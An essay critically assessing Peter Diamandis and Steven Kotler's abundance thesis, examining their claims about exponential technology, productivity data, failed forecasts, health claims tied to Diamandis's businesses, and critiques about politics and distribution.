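# Criticism of Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler's Abundance Thesis

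## What Diamandis and Kotler claim

The abundance thesis is the claim that technology can meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth within a generation. Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler set it out in their bestseller *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*, published in February 2012. Critics reply that Diamandis and Kotler oversell technology and neglect politics, distribution and ecological limits, and some add that the argument promotes Diamandis's businesses. The dispute is easier to judge now than in 2012, because the two men set a deadline in the mid-2030s and more than half of that time has passed.

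Diamandis has a medical degree from Harvard and degrees in molecular genetics and aerospace engineering from MIT. He founded the X Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs competitions with large cash prizes for technical breakthroughs. Kotler is a journalist who met Diamandis while covering the foundation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Abundance* review. They have written four books together. *Abundance* (2012) makes the case for expecting abundance. *Bold* (2015) is a manual for entrepreneurs who want to use the technologies that *Abundance* describes. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) covers the same technologies in business and daily life. According to Undark's *Book Review* (2020), the pair had by then "come to dominate the robust market in predicting the future." *We Are as Gods* came out on April 14, 2026. Kirkus Reviews' *We Are as Gods* notice calls it a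 "self-help manifesto" because its main concern is whether human minds can cope with the abundance that Diamandis and Kotler think has largely arrived.

### Scarcity as a problem of access

The first chapter, which Barnes & Noble's *Abundance* page reprints, opens with aluminum. The metal makes up 8.3 percent of the Earth's crust by weight, yet in the mid-1800s it was valued more highly than gold. At one banquet, Napoléon III gave aluminum utensils to the guests of honor and gold ones to everybody else. Aluminum never occurs in nature as a pure metal, and chemists had no cheap way to separate it from its ore. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently worked out how to do it with electricity, and the metal became cheap even though the amount in the ground had not changed.

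"Few resources are truly scarce," Diamandis and Kotler write; "they're mainly inaccessible." They give the example of an orange tree with bare lower branches, where oranges are scarce until somebody invents a ladder. About half of the 174 petawatts of solar power that hits the atmosphere reaches the surface, and that half is over five thousand times what humanity was using in 2008. Some 97 percent of the planet's water is salty, so a technology that could cheaply desalinate a tiny fraction of it would end water shortages.

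In this chapter, Diamandis and Kotler argue against people who conclude that humanity must use less. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to warn that population and consumption were outrunning resources. One Planet Living, a conservation program, starts from the estimate that if everyone lived like an average North American, humanity would need five planets. Diamandis and Kotler accept efficiency but object to treating it as the only option. They would rather increase the supply of resources than divide the existing supply into smaller shares.

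The aluminum story shows that a resource can be plentiful in the ground and still scarce in practice because no one has a practical way to extract it, so counting known supplies is a poor way to predict shortages. It is much weaker evidence that a method will arrive on time or be cheap. Hall and Héroult's process moved the bottleneck from chemistry to electricity generation. Desalination likewise needs energy and pipes, and a figure for total sunlight doesn't account for the cost of panels, batteries and wires.

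### Four forces, and what doubling does

Diamandis and Kotler argue that four forces will make access cheap this time. The first and most important is exponential technology, meaning any technology whose performance for its price keeps doubling at a roughly steady interval. Their examples include computing, sensors, artificial intelligence, robotics, biotechnology, 3-D printing and nanotechnology.

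Doubling is easy to underestimate. If a dollar buys one unit of computing today and the amount doubles every two years, it will buy 32 units after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. If the amount grew by one unit every two years instead, the dollar would buy 11 units after twenty years. In general, performance after *t* years is the starting level times 2 to the power *t*/*T*, where *T* is the doubling time. Almost all of the gain comes late, so a technology that improves this way can look unimpressive for years before it has much effect.

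Diamandis and Kotler's favorite illustration is the mobile phone. Reason's *A More Better Future*, a review by the magazine's science correspondent Ronald Bailey, repeats their figures of 10 million subscribers in 1990 and more than 5.6 billion by the time of the book. That is about nine doublings, or one every two and a half years. The book's first chapter says that 2 percent of people in Africa had a mobile phone in 2000 and 28 percent in 2009, with 70 percent expected in 2013. This growth is impressive, but the African figures also show it slowing. The share doubled about every 2.4 years up to 2009 and was expected to take about three years per doubling after that, and one more doubling would have passed 100 percent. The phone example conflates the spread of a product, which has a ceiling, with the performance of the chips inside it, which can keep climbing after the product's spread has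 slowed.

A larger question is how much of what poor people lack is on such a curve. Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, debated Diamandis on public radio in 2012. In ITIF's *my new book title “eh future will be okay”* (2012), Atkinson complained that Diamandis "thinks 'Moore's law' applies to everything." Moore's law is the observation that the price of computer processing halves about every two years. Atkinson pointed out that it covers only information technology, that goods and human services make up a much bigger part of the economy, and that construction had been getting less productive for two decades.

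Diamandis and Kotler argue that computing will enter all other fields and lower their costs. The possible savings depend on how much of a product's cost computing can affect. If design and control software make up a tenth of the cost of a house, making them free cuts that cost by only a tenth, however fast chips improve. Larger savings require technology that replaces labor and materials, which is why robotics and 3-D printing matter so much to the argument. In 2012, neither had a record of improvement like that of computer chips.

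The other three forces are groups of people. Do-it-yourself innovators are small teams that do what only governments and large companies once could. The first chapter cites Burt Rutan's privately built spacecraft and Craig Venter's race with the US government to sequence the human genome. Technophilanthropists are people who got rich from technology and spend the money on large social problems, as Bill Gates has done with malaria. The rising billion are the world's poor, who become customers and inventors as they come online. Diamandis and Kotler write that each force has "enormous potential" alone and that exponential technology amplifies all of them.

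### From clean water to freedom

Diamandis and Kotler arrange their goals in a pyramid with three levels. Water, food and shelter are at the bottom. Energy, education and access to communications and information are in the middle, and health and freedom are at the top. They say all of these goals can be achieved within 25 years.

Water is an example of how the forces should combine. When the book came out, about a billion people lacked safe drinking water and 2.6 billion lacked basic sanitation. Exponential technology provides nanoscale filters, as well as sensor networks that find leaks and could cut the water needed for irrigation nearly in half. Inventors turn these advances into devices like the Slingshot, a purifier that, according to The Christian Science Monitor, can make anything wet pure enough to inject. In Diamandis and Kotler's scheme, technophilanthropists can then pay for what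 no company will yet fund, and the rising billion become a market worth serving.

Diamandis and Kotler also expect each benefit to lead to others. In Reason's summary of the argument, clean water reduces child deaths from waterborne disease. When more children survive, parents have fewer children and population growth slows. Women with smaller families can take paid work, and the household has more to spend on each child's schooling. One water purifier therefore counts toward several levels of the pyramid. This is the most attractive part of the book, and the first link is solid, since dirty water does kill children. The later links depend on things a purifier can't provide, such as jobs open to women and schools worth paying for.

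The thesis also has a modest version and an ambitious one, and it matters which one a critic is attacking. The modest version is about basic needs. The ambitious version promises goods "once reserved for the wealthy few" to anyone who needs or even desires them, and the first chapter asks readers to imagine nine billion people with "top-tier medical care" and personalized education. A village with a clean well and a clinic would satisfy the modest version but fall far short of the ambitious one. Diamandis and Kotler mostly write that humanity "will be able to" provide these things, which could turn out true even if nobody provides them. Yet the book is exciting because of the prospect that people will actually get them.

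### Why the authors expect disbelief

Before presenting most of the technology, Diamandis and Kotler spend several chapters on why readers will resist their message. They blame negativity bias, the tendency to notice and remember threats and bad news more than good news. Missing a danger could kill our ancestors, while missing a piece of good luck did little harm, so evolution favored brains that overreact to threats. They emphasize the role of the amygdala, a small structure in the brain that responds quickly to possible danger. In their account, news organizations sell fear because it attracts attention, and the public becomes convinced that the world is getting worse even as most measures of human welfare improve.

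Explaining pessimism by negativity bias makes any doubt about the forecast look like a symptom of that bias. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer meant it as praise to write that Diamandis and Kotler "keenly dismantle your defenses," but that is also a reason for caution, since some of those defenses may be good ones. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Somebody might expect hunger to persist into the late 2030s purely because of frightening headlines, and be right. Negativity bias is a reason to distrust general impressions and look up the numbers, which works well against a vague feeling that everything is in decline. It doesn't weaken an objection like Atkinson's about construction costs, which already rests on numbers, and it can't settle a forecast, for which the numbers don't exist yet.

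Atkinson also applied the diagnosis to Diamandis and Kotler themselves, suggesting that they have an "anti-amygdala" that lets through only "a very narrow slice of the world that is good." That description is unfair, since the first chapter lists vanishing fish stocks and drying aquifers, and the book briefly discusses bioterrorism, cybercrime and unemployment caused by automation. But he is right about the selection of technologies. The book collects promising prototypes, so readers can't learn from it how many promising prototypes fail, which a forecaster would want to know.

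Kotler still relies on this psychology. *Technology Solved Scarcity—Now Comes the Hard Part*, his and Diamandis's 2026 summary of their latest book, gives as a favorite example *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), a study of Upworthy, a website that set out to spread positive stories. The study's design is strong. Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 54,000 headlines and 205 million showings. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

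Kotler reports the figure correctly, but it is a relative change in a small number. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so one more negative word raises it to about 1.42 percent, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appears. The results for particular emotions are a bigger problem for a theory based on threat detection. Words expressing sadness raised clicks, words expressing anger had no clear effect, and words expressing fear lowered them, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

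*Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the randomization in 22 percent of the tests in the Upworthy archive. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *about the archive* page, its team then worked with the researchers on six published studies that used the archive and found that the fault had not materially affected any earlier result. The effect is therefore probably real but small.

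Kotler also says that social media users are twice as likely to click on negative news, and he credits a recent Cambridge study. The most likely source is *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024), which found that users were 1.91 times as likely to *share links* to negative articles. Sharing, unlike clicking, is public, and people do the two for different reasons. The study compared 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites without random assignment, and the gap was far larger on Facebook (98 percent more posts) than on Twitter (34 percent more).

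*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers a wider sample of six countries and reaches a different result, stated in its title. In every country, some outlets gained engagement from negative posts and others lost it. The researchers offer this as the reason studies of a few outlets can find an effect that disappears in a broader set. Taken together, the studies suggest that people do attend to bad news, but that Kotler and Diamandis's phrase "bad news is a business plan" describes some publishers rather than the news in general.

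### The welcome, and the charge of solutionism

Many reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly's review of *Abundance* (2012) found "a compelling case for optimism over dread." The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer saw "no hype" in it and praised its honesty. The publisher's blurb on the Barnes & Noble page makes the Monitor's review sound slightly more favorable by joining two separate passages. It quotes the newspaper as calling *Abundance* a "riveting page-turner" and, after an ellipsis, a book that offers a future worth fighting for. In the review, the first phrase leads into an aside, "(hasn't soothsaying always been popular?)", and the second comes from the closing lines. The ellipsis removes a joke at Diamandis and Kotler's expense but doesn't misrepresent the review, which was warm throughout.

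In a favorable review for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Bailey wrote that Diamandis and Kotler made "a pretty persuasive case that the future will be better than many people think," which is a much weaker claim than abundance for all. He thought their main flaw was ignoring the institutions that made technological progress possible, including the rule of law, property rights and free speech.

Critics of Silicon Valley call a related failing "solutionism", a term the technology writer Evgeny Morozov popularized in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). It means recasting complex social and political matters as problems with a technical fix. In a review of the book for the London School of Economics, the media scholar Alison Powell explains the objection that concentrating on solutions makes it harder to think critically about what the problem is, or whether there is one. Her examples are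 predictive policing and the hope of curing obesity through social networks. She doesn't mention Diamandis or Kotler, so applying the term to *Abundance* goes beyond her review.

Diamandis and Kotler's argument fits some levels of their pyramid better than others. A better purifier is part of the answer to a lack of clean water, even if someone must also install and maintain it. The argument fits freedom less well. Phones and websites can help citizens expose a corrupt official, and Bailey gives a Kenyan site for reporting bribes as an example. But whether the official then loses the job depends on courts, elections and who controls the police, none of which improves exponentially.

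## Growth, forecasts and the authors' businesses

Writing for ITIF in 2012, Atkinson also tried to put a number on abundance, which he said economists measure by output and productivity. He started with a median world income of about $800 a year and calculated what it would be after 25 years of growth. At 3.5 percent a year, which he gave as the average growth of global productivity over the previous couple of decades, it would reach about $1,900. At 7 percent, faster than the world economy had ever grown, it would reach about $4,000. He wrote that this would be welcome to somebody living on $800, but "a far cry from GLOBAL ABUNDANCE."

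### The $800 starting point

Compounded annually over 25 years, growth of 3.5 percent multiplies income by 2.36, and growth of 7 percent multiplies it by 5.43. The higher rate turns $800 into about $4,340, so Atkinson's figure for his optimistic case was slightly too low. The starting figure matters far more, and he gave no source for it.

The figure of $800 a year, or $2.19 a day, looks too low. The Dish's *The World’s Average Income* (2013) quotes the development economist Charles Kenny, who put the global median at $3 to $4 a day. Phelps and Crabtree's *Worldwide, Median Household Income About $10,000* reports a much higher figure of $2,920 per person per year, or $8 a day, from Gallup surveys in 131 countries and regions between 2006 and 2012. Gallup's figure is in international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar buys in the United States (Our World in Data, *Median income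 or consumption per day*, 2026). Some of the gap between the estimates arises because Gallup asked people for their household's income before tax, while surveys in poorer countries usually add up what households consume.

The table applies three growth rates to each starting point. The lowest, 2.2 percent, is roughly what the world achieved between 2012 and 2024.

| Median income at the start | After 25 years at 2.2% | At 3.5% | At 7% |
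|---|---|---|---|
| $800 (ITIF) | $1,380 | $1,890 | $4,340 |
| $1,280, or $3.50 a day (The Dish) | $2,200 | $3,020 | $6,930 |
| $2,920 (Phelps and Crabtree) | $5,030 | $6,900 | $15,850 |

If the calculation starts from Gallup's figure, Atkinson's conclusion about the 7 percent case fails. A family of four with $15,850 each would have about $63,000 a year at American prices, which is more than the median American household had in 2012, and most people would call that abundance. The calculation shows that the thesis depends on much faster growth and on the gains reaching the median person, but not that the world would stay poor even if productivity growth doubled.

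### Productivity since 2012

Productivity growth has not sped up. The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) shows global output per hour growing 2.8 percent a year in 2000–2007 and 2.4 percent in 2011–2019. After that, the yearly rate ranged from 0.4 to 3.3 percent. Compounded from 2012 to 2024, these rates made an hour of work about a third more productive. Even the 3.5 percent that Atkinson offered as ordinary would have made it 56 percent more productive, and his 7 percent would have multiplied its productivity by 2.4.

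The World Bank's figures are worse. Its study *Global Productivity* reports that productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent in 2007 to 1.4 percent in 2016, and its *Productivity Growth Threatened by COVID-19 Disruptions* (2020) calls the slowdown the steepest, longest and broadest of recent decades.

China is the big exception. Its output per hour grew 9.5 percent a year in 2000–2007 and 7.9 percent in 2011–2019, so 7 percent is possible for a very large country over a long period. But China started far behind and could adopt machines and methods that richer countries already had. Even in 2024, an hour of work there produced 22 percent of what it did in the United States. In the US, which had most of the leading computing companies, output per hour grew only 0.8 percent a year in 2011–2019. If exponential technology were already raising productivity across whole economies, the effect should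 have been easiest to see there.

Atkinson argued that Moore's law covers only computing and that invention gets harder. He said Thomas Edison could develop the light bulb with a small group because the problem wasn't very complex, whereas Alzheimer's researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

Diamandis and Kotler can fairly reply that income figures can miss cheaper and better goods. When a phone replaces a camera, a map and an encyclopedia, its owner is better off but may spend less. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and good home internet. He also recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would be no more important to the economy than the fax machine, a warning against dismissing a technology early.

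The reply is strongest for communications and information, which are in the middle of the authors' pyramid, and much weaker for food, shelter and surgery. Free maps don't lower a family's rent, and poorer families spend a larger share of their money on food.

Computing doesn't always get cheaper on schedule, either. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, demand from AI companies has pushed up the prices of some inputs, such as memory chips, over the past two years, and buyers of consumer electronics are now paying part of the increase. Engineers can keep improving a chip while its price rises, because the price also depends on how many chips the factories can make.

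### Whether AI has changed the trend

AI is the best reason to think that the figures up to 2024 are a poor guide to the 2030s. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), productivity in American business outside farming grew 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. That improvement only returns productivity growth to its average since 1947.

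Economists disagree about how much of the recent pickup in productivity to credit to AI. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports the optimistic case, which relies on a "J-curve" in which companies lose some output while they learn to use a new technology and gain a lot later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects so far and think the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

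Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between them. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports his guess in July 2026 that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected growth to settle around 2.5 percent a year, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He said that perhaps a tenth of companies had worked out how to use AI well, which leaves plenty of room for the others to catch up.

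In November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. By the third quarter, spending on data centers exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. Furman called signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and left them out of the estimate.

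Furman's 0.3 percent therefore measures the effect of building and equipping data centers. It provides very little evidence of how the computers inside will eventually affect the supply of goods, which is what matters to the abundance thesis. His construction figures are more of a problem for Diamandis and Kotler. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22 percent. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) is as restrained as Atkinson was in 2012. It predicts that AI's effects over the next decade will "probably not be revolutionary," though with luck AI will help with slow growth.

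### Six forecasts

The most successful of Diamandis and Kotler's narrower forecasts concerns the rising billion. In 2012, according to Atkinson, Diamandis was counting on 3 billion more people coming online soon. Kotler and Diamandis now put the number of people online at about 2.4 billion in 2012 and more than 5.5 billion in 2025, an increase of just over 3 billion, so he got the number right. Diamandis also expected the newcomers to be innovators. Atkinson objected that most of them would have less than eight years of schooling and wouldn't be curing cancer, and the growth in internet users doesn't show which man was right about that.

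Under the general deadline in *Abundance*, home 3-D printers and vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked layers, have until the mid-2030s, but both are behind schedule. 3D Systems, a leading manufacturer, stopped making its Cube home printer at the end of 2015. Hobbyists can now buy better machines for a few hundred dollars, but most households still buy their goods ready-made. The 2020 book, *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*, claimed that vertical farming was progressing "at an incredible rate." Since then AeroFarms and Plenty, two of the best-known American vertical-farming companies, have filed for bankruptcy, and a third, Bowery, has closed. Indoor farms have to pay for light that fields get free, and better lamps and software can only partly offset that cost while electricity is expensive.

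The other three forecasts come from one scenario in the 2020 book. Katie Hafner, a journalist who covers health care, described it in her review for Undark. In 2028, a traveler leaves home in Cleveland in a self-driving Uber. She then rides a Hyperloop, Elon Musk's proposed system of passenger pods traveling at up to 760 miles per hour, and transfers to an Uber Elevate air taxi to Manhattan. A second self-driving car drops her on Wall Street 59 minutes after she left home.

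Self-driving cars have made the most progress. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other cities. But Uber sold both its air taxi and self-driving divisions in December 2020, within a year of the book's publication. Hyperloop One, the best-funded company trying to build Musk's system, shut down at the end of 2023. Nobody is building a tube from Cleveland to New York, so this trip will not be possible in 2028.

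The timetable was implausible even if all the machines had worked. Cleveland is about 400 miles from Manhattan in a straight line, a trip that would take 32 minutes at the Hyperloop's top speed. The remaining 27 minutes would have to cover two car rides, a flight, every transfer, and the pod's acceleration and braking.

The 2020 book's main idea is convergence, meaning that technologies achieve more in combination than alone. That may be right about their effects, but the scenario needs several technologies at once, which is less likely than having any one of them. If the cars, the pods and the air taxis each had an even chance of being ready by 2028, and the chances were independent, there would be a one in eight chance of all three being ready.

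Six forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and a reviewer has a strong incentive to pick the most extravagant scenario in a book. The pattern still fits Atkinson's objection. Internet access spread through networks and phones that companies were already selling by the million, and self-driving cars use existing roads, whereas the Hyperloop needed hundreds of miles of new construction.

### Kotler's figures for 2026

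Kotler and Diamandis say that technology's ability to meet basic needs "has shifted from debate to data." As evidence, they say that over the last 20 years, over 200 million people have escaped extreme poverty, more than a billion have gained electricity and over two billion have gained safe drinking water.

Kotler's poverty figure is much too low, so he understates one of the best pieces of evidence on his side. Knoema's *Poverty headcount ratio at $1.9 PPP a day*, which republishes World Bank data, puts the share of the world's population below that line at 20.4 percent in 2005 and 10.7 percent in 2013. World population was about 6.5 billion and 7.2 billion in those years, so the number of poor people fell by more than 550 million in eight years. The pandemic reversed only a small part of that decline.

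In the same series, the share had already fallen to 13.5 percent by 2011, before *Abundance* came out. Most of the drop from 2005 to 2013 therefore happened too early for the book to have predicted it, though the drop does support the authors' complaint that the public overlooks good news.

The claims about electricity and water are about right. International agencies agree that well over a billion people have gained electricity since the mid-2000s and that around 670 million still lacked it in 2023. The World Health Organization and UNICEF report that roughly two billion people gained a safe water supply between 2000 and 2020, and that about 2.1 billion, a quarter of humanity, still lacked one in 2024. *Abundance* gives a lower figure of about a billion because it uses an older definition, under which the problem now looks nearly solved. The agencies now require the water to be at home,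 available when needed and free of contamination.

Kotler's smartphone figure is wrong. He says that roughly a billion people owned one in 2012 and that by 2025 the number was "over seven billion, close to 90 percent of the planet." A few lines earlier he puts the number of people online at a little over 5.5 billion, which would leave some 1.5 billion smartphone owners who never go online. Ninety percent of the planet would also have to include many young children. Seven billion is close to the industry's count of smartphone *subscriptions*, and many people have more than one. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated in 2023 that about 4.3 billion people owned a smartphone. That is still a remarkable rise from a billion, but it means nearly half the world did not own one, disproportionately the poor people whom the abundance thesis is supposed to help.

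### What Hafner found in the health chapter

Hafner's review is the most useful check on how Diamandis and Kotler handle evidence, because she examined the chapter on her own subject, health, and called experts. Undark's headline called the book "starry-eyed," but Hafner credited it with a clear explanation of blockchain and down-to-earth passages on clean water and cheap energy. The third sentence of the health chapter mistakenly says that pulmonary hypertension, a rare lung disorder, "infects" about 2,000 Americans, where the authors presumably meant "affects."

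A bigger mistake concerns the same disease. The book implies that a drug from United Therapeutics raised the number of Americans living with it from 2,000 to 40,000. Two specialists told Hafner that new drugs had helped, but that doctors had also become more aware of the disease and were diagnosing it earlier. Arithmetic supports them, because the number of people living with a disease is roughly the number of new cases per year times how long patients live with it. If new diagnoses had stayed level, a twentyfold increase would have required patients to live twenty times as long. Before modern treatment they typically lived less than three years after diagnosis, so with the drug they would have had to live more than fifty.

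The chapter also promotes Human Longevity, a company Diamandis co-founded that sells a package of genome sequencing, whole-body MRI and other scans. According to the book, 14.4 percent of its patients had significant problems that needed immediate intervention, including tumors and aneurysms. Hafner objected that the book doesn't give the rate of false positives. It also doesn't mention overtreatment, such as unnecessary stents, or the lack of evidence that this kind of screening improves outcomes.

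The chance of a false positive rises when one visit covers many conditions. If a scan checks for ten unrelated conditions and wrongly flags each in 5 percent of healthy people, about 40 percent of healthy people will get at least one false alarm. The 14.4 percent may consist mostly of real disease, but even then some of the tumors might never have caused harm. To learn whether the scans help, researchers would have to compare people who had them with similar people who didn't.

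Swedish researchers have run that kind of comparison for a narrower use of AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a randomized trial of AI-supported mammography with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI.

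The trial is good evidence for the 2020 book's prediction that AI would diagnose illness, and the lighter workload makes it more plausible that medical technology can save money, which Hafner doubted. But the trial doesn't support the 14.4 percent figure, because mammography screens for one disease in a group of women at known risk, and radiologists were still involved. Whole-body scans for anyone who can pay need a separate trial.

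### Diamandis's businesses

Human Longevity is one of several Diamandis ventures that stand to gain if readers believe the books. Others include the X Prize Foundation, now called XPRIZE, and Singularity University, which he co-founded in 2008 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil to teach executives and entrepreneurs about exponential technology. He also has two ventures whose names echo the titles of his books with Kotler: BOLD Capital Partners, a venture capital firm, and Abundance 360, a membership program for business leaders.

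The connection goes back to *Abundance*, whose first chapter includes among its examples Burt Rutan's spacecraft, which won the foundation's $10 million prize. Ashbrook's *Will Innovation Save Us?*, the web page for the radio debate between Diamandis and Atkinson, has a photograph of Diamandis with the crew and backers after the spacecraft's flight on October 4, 2004.

Diamandis does little to hide any of this. The same page introduces him as head of the foundation, and his and Kotler's 2026 summary calls him the founder of over 25 companies. Hafner criticized the scans sharply but didn't accuse him of concealing his stake in the company that sells them. She noted that the 2020 book's afterword advertises the authors as keynote speakers, and reported that Diamandis's agency put his fee at $100,000 to $200,000 per talk. Atkinson had made a similar point in 2012, writing that for anyone who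 wants a bestseller, "total exaggeration is the way to get there."

The ventures have had mixed results. XPRIZE is a substantial institution, though its Google-sponsored prize for a private Moon landing expired in 2018 without a winner. In 2025, XPRIZE awarded $50 million to the winner of a carbon removal competition that Musk had funded. Singularity University has struggled more. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Google was ending its grant to the organization, which was worth $1.5 million a year.

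A financial interest doesn't make a forecast false. Diamandis may have started these companies because he believed the forecasts, and an investor who bets on his own predictions has some reason to get them right. But that incentive is weaker than it looks, because a venture capitalist can do well if most of his investments fail and one succeeds spectacularly. He can sensibly back ten forecasts that are each unlikely to come true, while someone waiting for a clinic needs the one about clinics to be right. Speakers are also paid years before anyone can check their predictions.

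Checking whether the mistakes favor the business is a better test of bias than noting that the business exists. The pulmonary hypertension story and the 14.4 percent figure both make medical technology look more effective than the evidence supports, and the 14.4 percent figure helps to sell a Diamandis product. The smartphone figure also makes the thesis look stronger. But the poverty figure is wrong by hundreds of millions in the direction that weakens the thesis, which looks more like carelessness than salesmanship. The health claims call for the most caution because Diamandis is the doctor, the author and the seller.

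## Politics, distribution and ecological limits

Even if every invention in *Abundance* worked as described, someone would have to pay for it, maintain it and decide who gets it. Timothy Ogden, reviewing the book for the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2012, thought Diamandis and Kotler had barely considered this. He called the book "techno-utopianism at its worst" and wrote that they had "devastatingly mistaken symptoms for problems." His criticism is close to the charge of solutionism, but it is easier to check because he tied it to particular projects.

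### Laptops and water

One of the projects was One Laptop per Child, which supplied cheap laptops to schoolchildren in about 40 countries. *Abundance* praises it despite what Ogden called "a complete lack of evidence of positive impact."

He was right about the evidence. *Technology and Child Development* (2012), which came out in the same month as the book, reported a randomized trial in 319 primary schools in rural Peru. The program raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18, and the children used them at school and at home. After 15 months, their math and language scores had not improved, though they did somewhat better on tests of general cognitive skills.

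Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, used ten years of data from 531 Peruvian schools because fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn how to use laptops. They found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing school or on enrolling at a university. A later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), rules out a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations on second-grade exams. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The comparison schools also received some laptops from 2011 on, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the early years, when the gap in access was wider.

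The laptops had little effect in the classroom. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training, and many did, but their digital skills didn't improve and they used computers in lessons only slightly more than before. Children became better at operating that particular laptop but no better at using the internet.

Technology can still be useful in schools. Cueto and colleagues point to programs that raised scores by combining computers with extra teaching time and guided lessons. Diamandis and Kotler could also argue, perhaps rightly, that a good AI tutor would do far more than a 2009 laptop. But somebody would still have to fit the tutor into the school day, which is the step that failed in Peru.

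For his other example, water, Ogden quoted the book's statements that "community support is the most critical component for any water solution" and that maintenance workers need incentives. Diamandis and Kotler knew about the problem, but Ogden complained that they treated it as solved once they had stated it and went back to looking for a technical breakthrough. The handpump is a simple, proven machine, yet Tim Foster and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about one in four in sub-Saharan Africa was out of order at any given time.

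The Slingshot purifier's running cost is a further difficulty. In *Abundance is our future*, a TED conference talk in California, Diamandis (2012) said the machine could make a thousand liters of clean water a day for less than two cents a liter. He had "every confidence" that a trial by Coca-Cola would succeed and that the company would then take the machine to 206 countries. No rollout on that scale followed. At two cents a liter, a family of five using 20 liters each would pay $2 a day, which is out of reach for the people who most need clean water. Drinking water alone would cost the family about 30 cents a day.

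Ogden also mocked the book's enthusiasm for home 3-D printers, which he thought solved a problem of the richest 1 percent. In a comment under the review, Rosen (2012) answered that mobile phones had also started as toys for the rich but later helped poor people in India and elsewhere. This is the best reply to Ogden, and it explains a lot about which technologies spread. Phone companies repair their towers because callers pay by the minute. A village pump usually earns no such income, so its upkeep depends on a committee, a charity or a local government.

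### Who pays for research

Governments are nearly absent from the four forces. Diamandis closed his TED talk with Foldit, an online game in which players work out how proteins fold, to show how much ordinary people can now achieve. Its best player was an executive assistant from Manchester. But the game came from a public university, the University of Washington, with money from the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation. Diamandis also said that people were better at folding proteins than the best computers. That was no longer true by 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperformed earlier methods. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that researchers, many of them publicly funded, had deposited in a free database.

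Atkinson argued in his 2012 critique for ITIF that government money had helped build technology companies. Intel sold much of its early output to the Pentagon, Oracle got started by working for the CIA, and Sergey Brin had a National Science Foundation grant when he conceived Google. Atkinson estimated that if all the billionaires gave away half their wealth, they would give $600 billion at most, or $30 billion a year over 20 years, and most of that would go to social causes. By comparison, the federal government was spending $145 billion a year on research and development.

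The comparison looks different now because billionaires have become much richer. *Forbes* put the wealth of American billionaires at $6.8 trillion in 2025. Giving away half of that over 20 years would provide $170 billion a year, not far below the roughly $200 billion the federal government now spends on research. But most billionaires have given away far less than half. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, spends about $9 billion a year.

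Private donors can still do things that governments won't, such as backing an odd idea early or funding work on a disease that affects few voters. Atkinson didn't deny this, but he objected to the idea that donors could replace public research, and he noted that Bill Gates himself was asking for more federal money for clean energy.

### The $7.1 million phone

An invention's benefits may go mainly to its owners, regardless of who pays for it. Kotler and Diamandis give an unusual answer to this worry in their 2026 summary. They say the average smartphone of 2010 contained over a million dollars' worth of 1980s technology, and the same calculation today gives about $7.1 million. If wealth means access to capabilities, they write, then nearly seven billion people "have become multimillionaires over the past decade."

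A passage from *Abundance* quoted by Econlib (2012) lists the camera, stereo, encyclopedia and other goods that a phone replaced, and values them at "more than $10,000." Readers of the site objected that a stereo or an encyclopedia lasted for decades, while a phone needs replacing every few years and comes with a monthly bill. Another reader defended the book by calculating that 16 gigabytes of phone memory alone would have cost $64,000 at the 1992 price of $4 a megabyte. This method does not measure anyone's wealth, because the same phone's value depends on which parts one prices.

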